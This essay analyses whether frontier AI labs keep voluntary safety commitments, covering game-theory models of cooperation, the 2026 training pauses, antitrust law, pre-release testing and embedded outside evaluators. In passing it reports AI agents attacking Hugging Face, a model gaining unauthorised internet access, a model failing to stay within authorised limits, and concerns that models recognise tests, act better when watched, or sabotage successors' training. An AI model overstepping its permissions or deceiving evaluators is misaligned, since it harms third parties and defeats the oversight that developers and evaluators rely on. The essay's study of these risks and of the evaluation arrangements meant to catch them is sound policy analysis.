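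These figures are approximate. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the later checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Anthropic makes Claude and is one of the companies in the study, though the results are not favorable to it. The models agreed well on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, but much less on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, and the difference between 64% and 30% depends on that distinction. There is also no comparison with other industries, so nobody knows whether these rates are unusually high.

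Still, even the lenient figure counts against the view that a company may release itself by revising its policy. That view is most persuasive when the company gives notice, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. A silent revision fails even Scanlon's weaker duty to warn, and no one, including co-signers, can consent to a change they have not noticed. Zhu recommends that developers list every material change and its direction. They would still be releasing themselves, but a researcher considering a job or a hospital considering a contract could see which promises remained.

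## What keeps competitors to a norm when nobody can punish them centrally?

Hume thought that people who expect to deal with each other again can keep agreements without a ruler, because anyone who cheats loses the others' future help. Game theorists have worked out when that threat is strong enough to prevent cheating.

Suppose two developers agree to test every new model for a month before release. Each generation of models is one round. If both comply, each earns 3. If one secretly skips the tests, it reaches the market first and earns 5, while the other earns nothing. If both skip them, neither gets ahead, customers distrust both, and each earns 1. A single round is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer earns more by cheating whatever the other does. Both therefore cheat and earn 1 when they could have earned 3.

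If the developers expect many rounds, each can adopt a simple policy: comply until the other cheats, then never comply again. Whether cheating pays now depends on how much a developer cares about the future. Let the *discount factor* d be the weight of the next round compared with this one, so that 1 in the next round is worth d today, and 1 in the round after that is worth d². Complying forever is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + ..., which adds up to 3/(1 − d). Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + d/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good if

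3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A developer that gives the next round at least half the weight of this one has no reason to cheat, as long as it expects its rival to follow the same policy. If each expects the other to cheat, both will cheat, however patient they are.

This calculation assumes that the rival finds out by the next round. If cheating stays hidden for k rounds, the cheat earns 5 in each of them before dropping to 1, and the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 0.5. So d must be at least about 0.79 for k = 3 and about 0.94 for k = 12.

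Secrecy therefore matters a great deal, and more for some norms than others. Everyone can see when a developer releases a model early, but rivals may not learn that it skipped an internal test, or used an unreleased model to speed up its own research, until somebody leaks it. So a norm about release dates could hold among fairly impatient companies that would break a norm about research.

A good argument for embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the access of an employee, is that they can shorten the time cheating stays hidden, even though they can't punish anyone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls them the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them, but *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz) reports that the labs have not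 given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because the labs have intellectual property to hide.

The discount factor also depends on how likely the company thinks a next round is. Suppose a company values the next round at 95% of this one, but thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody wins the race first and that nothing its rivals do will matter afterwards. Its discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. It will comply if cheating is detected after two rounds, which requires a discount factor of at least 0.71, but not if detection takes three. If it thinks the chance is 50%, it will cheat even if its rival would notice at once. If both companies know which round is the last, neither has a reason to comply in that round, so neither has a reason to comply in the round before, and so on back to the first.

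Amodei wants to slow down partly because he thinks AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors. If his rivals agree, they may also conclude that the race will end soon, which would make their promises harder to trust.

Punishment can also make the public less safe, because a rival punishes a developer that skips its tests by stopping its own. A rival that cares about safety might therefore not carry out the threat. With six signatories, a company that retaliates against one cheat also hurts four companies that did nothing wrong.

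### A race with one prize

The repeated game gives a small reward in every round, but many people in AI expect most of the reward to go to whoever first reaches some very advanced system. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of this kind. Two developers need a certain number of steps to reach a large prize, and at each step they either follow safety precautions or ignore them. Precautions slightly reduce a developer's payoff, and a developer that ignores them moves s times as fast. Whoever arrives first takes the prize, and they split it if they tie. A developer that always ignores precautions has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

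Han and colleagues sometimes call this setback a disaster, but in the main version of their model it affects only the developer that took the risk. "Collectively better" likewise means better on average for the developers, and the model does not include the public.

The table gives rough payoffs for a short race, in which the prize is worth far more than anything the developers earn along the way. In the table, a developer that cuts corners moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. Two safe developers get a payoff of 1 each, and reaching the prize sooner raises the payoff proportionally. A safe developer with a reckless rival gets almost nothing because it arrives second.

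| Chance of a setback | Both safe | Reckless, with a safe rival | Both reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

Two safe developers do better than two reckless ones if p is above 1 − 1/s, which is about 0.33 here. To predict what developers would do, Han and colleagues simulated 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing well. Safety spread only if p was above 1 − 1/(3s), or about 0.78. When p is between 0.33 and 0.78, all the developers would be better off if everyone were safe, but most become reckless.

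Developers face different problems at the lower and upper ends of this range. When p is 0.6, a developer with a safe rival gets 1.2 by being reckless and 1 by being safe, so they are back in the prisoner's dilemma. When p is 0.7, it gets only 0.9 by being reckless, so it would rather be safe if it could be sure its rival would be too. But if it thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or reckless, it gets 0.5 on average by being safe and about 0.68 by being reckless. A believable promise would therefore be enough when p is 0.7, even with no penalty for breaking it. Below about 0.67, a developer would be tempted to break its promise even if it completely trusted its rival.

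Retaliation doesn't help in a short race. Han and colleagues modelled developers that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. Such a developer falls behind a reckless rival in the first step and never catches up, because afterwards it only matches the rival's speed. Safe developers and those that copy their rivals do much better if the prize is very far away and everyday income matters more. As in the repeated game, a norm is harder to keep when the race is shorter.

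### Promises with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) extends the group's earlier work by letting two developers agree, before the race, to follow precautions at every step. The agreement holds only if both accept it. A developer that refuses may ignore the precautions without penalty, but one that accepts and then cuts corners can be slowed down.

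Han and colleagues considered punishment by the other developer, if it had kept the deal, or by an outside institution such as the European Union or the United Nations. In the main example, the penalty lowers the speed of a developer that breaks the deal from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a safe developer. A developer that punishes its rival also loses some speed.

These agreements helped most in the range of risk where recklessness would otherwise win. Developers that signed, kept the agreement and punished cheats became common, at least in the lower part of that range. Rivals that refused to sign could not exploit them, because they followed the precautions only with other signatories. When the risk was low enough that all developers gained from hurrying, they didn't sign, and nobody punished them. In *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, Han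 (2022) compares this with penalties for every reckless developer, which also discourage risks that would have been worth taking.

This result doesn't support the Accord, because the model assumes that someone can reliably slow down developers who sign and then cheat, although they are free not to sign. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers signed and cut corners anyway. Han and colleagues suggest that penalties could come from contracts or from damage to a cheat's public reputation. Under the Accord, Google has no obvious way to slow down Meta's training. A company that rents computing power to a developer could slow that developer's training if their contract allowed it.

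The model also lets a developer be safe with a rival that signs and reckless with one that doesn't, which real developers can't do. Anthropic has to train the same AI system whether it is competing with a signatory or with a Chinese lab that never signed, so one fast outsider could give all the signatories a reason to stop complying.

### What others do and what they expect

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains how people can keep to a norm even when they would gain by cheating. In her account, people follow a social norm because they prefer to, provided they believe that enough others follow it, and that enough others think they ought to follow it and may be prepared to punish them if they don't. This dependence on what others do and think makes social norms similar to Dworkin's conventions and different from convictions.

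A norm like this can change the developers' payoffs. Suppose each developer in the repeated example would be so ashamed of cheating a compliant rival that the 5 it earns by cheating is worth only 2 to it. It would then rather comply and earn 3, but only if its rival complies. If its rival cheats, it would feel no shame in cheating, so it cheats too. Mutual compliance and mutual cheating are then both stable, and which one results depends on what the developers expect of each other.

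Bicchieri thinks that a norm can exist without anyone following it. Every lab might be willing to slow down if the others did, yet none might do so because each expects the others to carry on. To an outsider, the race would look the same as if no lab cared. The labs' public statements may not do much to change their expectations of each other. In 2009, Bicchieri and Erte Xiao ran experiments in which they asked people to divide money with a stranger. When what others had done conflicted with what others thought people should do, participants followed what others had done. So if labs keep calling for restraint while they race, each will probably respond to the others' racing rather than their statements.

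*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) models when developers would follow ethical guidelines that nobody enforces. In the model, following the guidelines burdens each developer, but everyone may suffer if too few follow them. Cooperation is most likely when the group is small, the burden is light and people think the risk of failure is high. By this standard, the six signatories are well placed to keep a promise to hire auditors, but much less so to keep a promise to stop training for a year. An alarming incident could make a demanding promise easier to keep until people stop worrying about it.

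### What the models leave out

The race model's biggest omission is harm to the public. At a setback risk of 0.2, two reckless developers get 1.2 each and two safe ones get 1 each, so Han and colleagues would count recklessness as collectively better. Suppose each setback also caused outsiders a loss of L. Each reckless developer would then cause an expected loss of 0.2 × L, and recklessness would be worse overall whenever L was above 1, roughly what one safe developer earns. A serious AI accident could cause the public a far larger loss. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which the racers share the damage and got much the same results, but most possible victims are not in the race.

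In these models, everyone also agrees on what counts as cheating, but real developers have not settled even what counts as a test. Nobody knows the real probability of a disaster or how much safety work slows development. Some safety work may not slow it at all, because it also makes an AI system more reliable. The developers in these models start out equal, whereas a real leader has more room to delay than a company that is behind.

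*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how employees can spread a norm without central punishment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

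If job candidates favor developers that adopt safety measures, a developer that skips them loses staff, and cheating becomes less attractive even if rivals don't retaliate. But the evidence for this is Amodei's account of his own company, Anthropic. Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them. He also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front of AI development to have this influence, which pushes everyone to move faster. And the pressure works only for practices that candidates can see and care about.

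### Did the pauses of 2026 follow a norm?

AI companies slowed down several times in 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and work on its next model, Astra, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. Anthropic wrote in August that it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them gained unauthorised internet access. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

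None of this is strong evidence of a norm, because each company had a problem with its own models. A developer whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and worried customers, so it has good reason to stop even if it doesn't care what its rivals think. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Mark Zuckerberg similarly argues that labs have a strong incentive to correct their models because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. That incentive could easily explain the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, but not restraint over a danger that customers don't notice, such as a model that works well for them but also helps a stranger make a weapon.

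OpenAI says its September pause hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Even if it did, the company may have gained more by avoiding another incident than it lost.

Anthropic's next delay is better evidence of something beyond damage control. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that on 30 November the company postponed pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training its next model, from November until at least January. Amodei said no security incident prompted the decision. The company is also trying out a rule that, for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

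Smaller research projects continue during the delay and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The delay's cost is hard to judge. The outlet's Chinese edition, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16% that day, though a broker also recommended them and they joined a major stock index. It quotes a Semafor editor, Reed Albergotti, who thinks slowing down suits the labs because each new model costs so much more than the last.

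Even if the delay was expensive, a company that slows down alone is not following a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, because its choice doesn't depend on what others do. It is acting on conviction or in its own interest, perhaps hoping that a norm will follow. But Amodei also wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve its successors. That is about four to six times the 14 days Anthropic now waits on its own. He regards the 14 days as a first step, and the wait may grow, so competition can't explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that Anthropic would do considerably more if it could count on its rivals to do the same.

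Rivals have been most supportive where agreeing required little of them. When Amodei first called for the industry to slow down, on 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, the clearest case of one company publicly matching another. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the call. Yet by late November DeepMind's new head was attributing faster releases partly to AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Financial Times report relayed by ifeng's *AI巨头同日表态* (2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, did not think the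 industry needed to slow down.

OpenAI did not match the delay in November. In an essay published the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and said developers should prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. They also wanted common standards, so that slower companies don't lose out to faster ones. A company willing to slow down if others did would ask for this, but so would a company that had no intention of slowing down and wanted a respectable excuse.

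One way to tell these apart is to see what a company does after a rival goes first. It would be evidence of a norm if OpenAI or Google adopted a waiting period and cited Anthropic's as a reason, or if developers began to criticise a company that had none. So far the companies have mostly praised each other's principles and made their own decisions about training.

### When slowing down together is illegal

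A developer's promise to slow down if its rivals do could work in the models above, but it may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is a classic example. A developer may slow down on its own for any reason, but if it does so in exchange for a rival's promise to do the same, the two may have formed a cartel.

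In September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reports that the plaintiffs rely largely on executives' public replies to Amodei on 12 September. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged the pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs argue that consumers will get less for their money. They don't object to companies slowing down independently or asking Congress for rules.

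The case may well fail. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behavior among rivals does not by itself establish an agreement, and these companies have not behaved very similarly. Even so, the more openly they treat their restraint as something they owe one another, the stronger the evidence that a norm exists, and the easier it becomes to accuse them of conspiracy.

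A safety purpose is not enough to justify an agreement between competitors under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that engineers must not discuss fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defense because competition law does not let rivals argue that competition itself is harmful. An AI developer that defended an agreement by saying "we were racing too fast to be safe" would be making a rather similar argument.

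Lawyers disagree about how far antitrust law restricts safety agreements between AI labs. Clubic quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run and that the law protects limits necessary to a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs have described their plans badly and could have talked about developing safety protocols together, with slower releases as a side effect. This is partly a matter of presentation, but agreeing to test every model for biological dangers differs in substance from agreeing that nobody will train a larger model before March.

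Agreed standards can also make products worse. European carmakers once worked together on technology to clean exhaust gases, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and were fined about a billion dollars for it. If AI developers agreed to test for two weeks and no longer, so that none of them made the others look bad, they would deserve to be fined too. A norm that sets a minimum and leaves developers free to exceed it is much easier to defend.

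The companies disagree about what legal exemption they need, if any. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not have to wait for an exemption to begin, though the company has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

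Officials were unenthusiastic about the request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from newcomers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, offered to meet with any lab that had a specific concern.

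For most safety work, Kanter is probably right. In 2014 the two federal competition agencies said that companies were unlikely to get into trouble for sharing technical information about cyberattacks, and they could say the same about sharing information on dangerous behaviour in AI models. A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue, a process called business review. Companies that run joint research projects already have some protection under another statute. But there has been no official guidance on cooperation between competitors since December 2024, when the agencies withdrew the old guidelines. *The "Safety" Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in early 2026 and had issued nothing by the summer.

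These remedies help least with the speed of development. Mondaq points out that the 2014 statement covers technical threats but does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of their work or the timing of releases. The article also advises companies that cooperate to keep making their decisions independently. This is sensible legal advice, but companies that follow it can't give each other the assurance that the models require. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) shows that debate continued in mid-November over whether existing law was enough or companies needed clearer guidance.

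An exemption would let the companies make such an agreement but would not force them to keep it. It would also let a few rivals decide together how fast a technology should advance, without explaining themselves to anyone. If Congress granted an exemption, it should at least require the companies to publish the terms and let outsiders check that the agreement slows only what is dangerous.

A statute that imposed the same waiting period on everyone would avoid much of this. Developers that obey a law are not conspiring, and none would have to trust the others' promises. They may also lobby for such a law together, since American competition law generally protects joint appeals to the government. Amodei himself now says only legislation can ensure widespread compliance. But President Trump dismissed the September calls for regulation. Even with a statute, an official would still need a way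 to find out whether a developer had used a new model before the waiting period ended.

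## Has testing before release become a binding norm?

More than three years have passed since AI companies promised the White House in 2023 that they would test their models before release, a promise nobody could force them to keep.

The first systematic check, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers roughly the first half of that time. It breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. One indicator is whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, which is called external red-teaming. Two researchers independently scored sixteen companies, the fifteen that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. A company got a point only if its own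 publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their red-teaming covered every area of risk that the commitments mention. The companies did worst at protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where the average was 17% and eleven companies got nothing. (The paper's results section gives 22.9% for this, but the individual scores it describes work out at 17%.)

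These figures measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. A company that protects its models well but doesn't explain how gets a zero, the same score as one that leaves them unprotected. Companies may have good reason not to describe their defences in detail, since doing so helps attackers, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report things publicly. Some points were also very easy to earn. Every company got one for describing what its models can do, which it would have done anyway for marketing. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these problems and recommend that companies publish evidence of what they have done to keep each promise.

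The study also can't show that the promises changed what the companies did. Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, after they had signed, and included no company that hadn't signed. OpenAI had let the group that later became METR test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, four months before the White House announcement, so some of its later testing would probably have happened without any promise. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that this is because the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. Measuring an effect would require scoring the same companies before and after they signed and comparing them with similar companies that never did.

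### Letting governments test

Governments wanted to do some of the testing themselves. In 2023 Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, and ministers said leading developers had agreed to give it early access to their models. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet let the institute test a model before release, and that only Google DeepMind had come close. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out.

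In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. Wang and colleagues found no other good evidence that any of the sixteen companies they studied shared non-public safety information with the government. That November the US institute and its British counterpart published their first joint evaluation, of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the institutes tricked the model into giving answers that its safeguards should have prevented. Anthropic had released the model four weeks before the evaluation was published. The institutes had tested it before its release, as promised, but neither had the power to stop the release.

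An institute can also get early access to a system without red-teaming it before release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American institute, by then renamed CAISI, got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI used this access to learn how the system worked, then red-teamed the version OpenAI had already released.

The review process that Trump ordered in June 2026 is also voluntary, and three months later the White House had not published the framework for it. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily gone from keeping governments out to working with them regularly.

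Private testers have had similar trouble with access and time. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, that outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidate for launch. But when o3 came out in April 2025, METR said it had had relatively little time to evaluate it. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI was giving testers days for work that had once taken months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) consider limited access and short deadlines common across the industry, and warn that they make evaluations less rigorous. They add that the European Union's code of practice for AI models calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

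### Late reports and missing ones

Outsiders mostly learn about a developer's tests from the safety report, often called a system card or model card, that it publishes with a new model. In 2025, three developers released important models without one.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March. An executive told TechCrunch that the company had tested the model but had not published a report because it considered the release "experimental". Google published a short report about three weeks later. Time magazine reported that sixty British parliamentarians accused Google in August of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping them and that the UK institute had been among the model's testers.

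In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and told TechCrunch that it would not publish a separate safety report because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. In July xAI released Grok 4, which plainly was a frontier model, without a safety report. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic said it was reckless and broke with what other labs did. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card in August.

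None of the three companies said that its testing was a private matter. Google and OpenAI claimed exceptions, and xAI's adviser said that the company had done the more important half of what its critics wanted. As in the Nicaragua case, claiming an exception to a rule tends to confirm the rule. The criticism of Grok 4 is especially good evidence of a norm because it came from xAI's competitors, who appealed to a standard they thought xAI shared.

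But the exceptions weaken the rule. If we write Google's exception into it, as Rawls would suggest, the rule becomes "We will publish our safety tests when we release a model, unless we call the release experimental." That requires very little, because a company can call a release experimental while millions of people use it. OpenAI's exception is better, since a model weaker than those already on sale probably adds little danger, but it still depends on the company's own judgement of what counts as the frontier.

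The practice seems to have become firmer since then. When OpenAI updated its GPT-5.6 models in August 2026, it published a safety report with the update, although it concluded that the existing safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI appears to have followed a rule even when the usual reason for it was weak. But since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, so publishing one on time may now show compliance with the law rather than with a voluntary norm.

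General scorecards are less encouraging. In December 2025 Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published the third edition of its index of how much AI developers disclose, and the average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 to 40. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. The researchers had added new questions and new companies, which may account for part of the fall. Much of the index has little to do with safety tests. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for example, gives the company no points for its general description of how it gets its training data. The Future of Life Institute's index is more directly about safety, and no company scored above a C+ in either 2025 edition, though the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI and grades harshly.

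### Why the final version may be too late to test

All these promises concern release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, thinks this is the wrong moment for testing. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. By then the developer may have been using the model internally for months, and a badly behaved model could do serious harm in that time, for instance by sabotaging the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors every running copy of the model, and nobody can learn about those by testing the model alone. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

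Apollo's main example is the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was still developing the agents responsible, so even a perfect test of the final version would have come after the damage. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does the kind of work it recommends, but the example is still hard to rebut. A developer could fully keep the 2023 promise and still run a dangerous, untested model on its own computers.

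Apollo's solution is to embed evaluators, as Amodei and Altman both promised to do on 12 September 2026.

### METR moves into Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, six METR employees have desks, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify doing so. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team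 as they would to colleagues. METR's other researchers cannot see what the team is working on.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories, and METR can then object in public as long as it doesn't reveal what it removed. Only a few days before these terms were announced, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, to protect their trade secrets. The day before the announcement, METR published its own conditions, which included private interviews with staff and timely publication. A reputable evaluator can apparently bargain with a developer even without authority over it.

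METR's terms are unusual, however. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluator, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier will see less than METR but can also publish without permission, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing what Anthropic has written about chemical and biological weapons, is in that tier for now. Anthropic could truthfully call both METR and SecureBio outside evaluators, but if SecureBio published nothing, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had found nothing or Anthropic had refused permission.

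Anthropic writes that evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. METR largely meets this standard. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free use of their models. But Anthropic and Accenture, another of its evaluators, have each committed at least a billion dollars to a joint effort to develop new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. With that much at stake in the partnership, Accenture may find it hard to report that Anthropic's safeguards don't work.

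Even METR needs developers' goodwill, since it can't evaluate what they won't show it, and this could make it reluctant to criticize them. In May 2026, however, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems doing AI research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey of model use Anthropic relied on was too small and badly framed to show much. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This is only one case, but METR did not lose its access after a severe review.

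### Access and evidence

An evaluator may learn a great deal inside a company without the public learning much, a problem summed up in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). METR's next report on Anthropic illustrates this. From August to October 2026, its researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out how far AI was speeding up the company's research. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the rate of a year earlier, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

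Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He also pointed out that this review began before the embedded evaluations and is separate from them.

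McCandlish's argument is plausible, and it will also apply to many future reports, since the most alarming facts about a developer's progress are often the most useful to its rivals. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and its staff disagreed on some points, according to Scripps News. If the public can't see the evidence, the next best thing might be for a second evaluator to examine the same material and publish its own conclusion. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators, but they would have better grounds to do so if the two agreed.

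### Altman's promise and OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in a post called "Our first phase of embedded assessments". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises their tasks. Apollo will examine whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and test its monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own evaluations of alignment. Goodfire, which analyses what goes on inside models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

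Altman had promised "employee-like access". Apollo Research has published the terms of its agreement in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and on social media, so readers can compare them with what METR got at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| What they can see | About what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, with a few exceptions | Material on agreed claims, models and periods |
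| Whom they can talk to | Staff, as colleagues would | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| What they can publish | Their findings, without a company veto | Their findings, but information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| What the company can remove | Information in a few narrow categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
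| Right to complain | METR can publicly dispute redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions and refusals limit its conclusions |

Safety researchers complained at once that this was not what Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would probably deter employees who wanted to report a problem discreetly.

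Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, was harsher. He called Altman's words an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI had recently fired Korbak and two other safety employees, so he may not be neutral, but he knows unusually well what outside investigators need. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is friendlier. He thinks OpenAI chose good partners and deserves credit for acting voluntarily, but that the arrangement plainly falls short of the pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, which requires only an external auditor or evaluator, and did not mention Altman's statement of 12 September.

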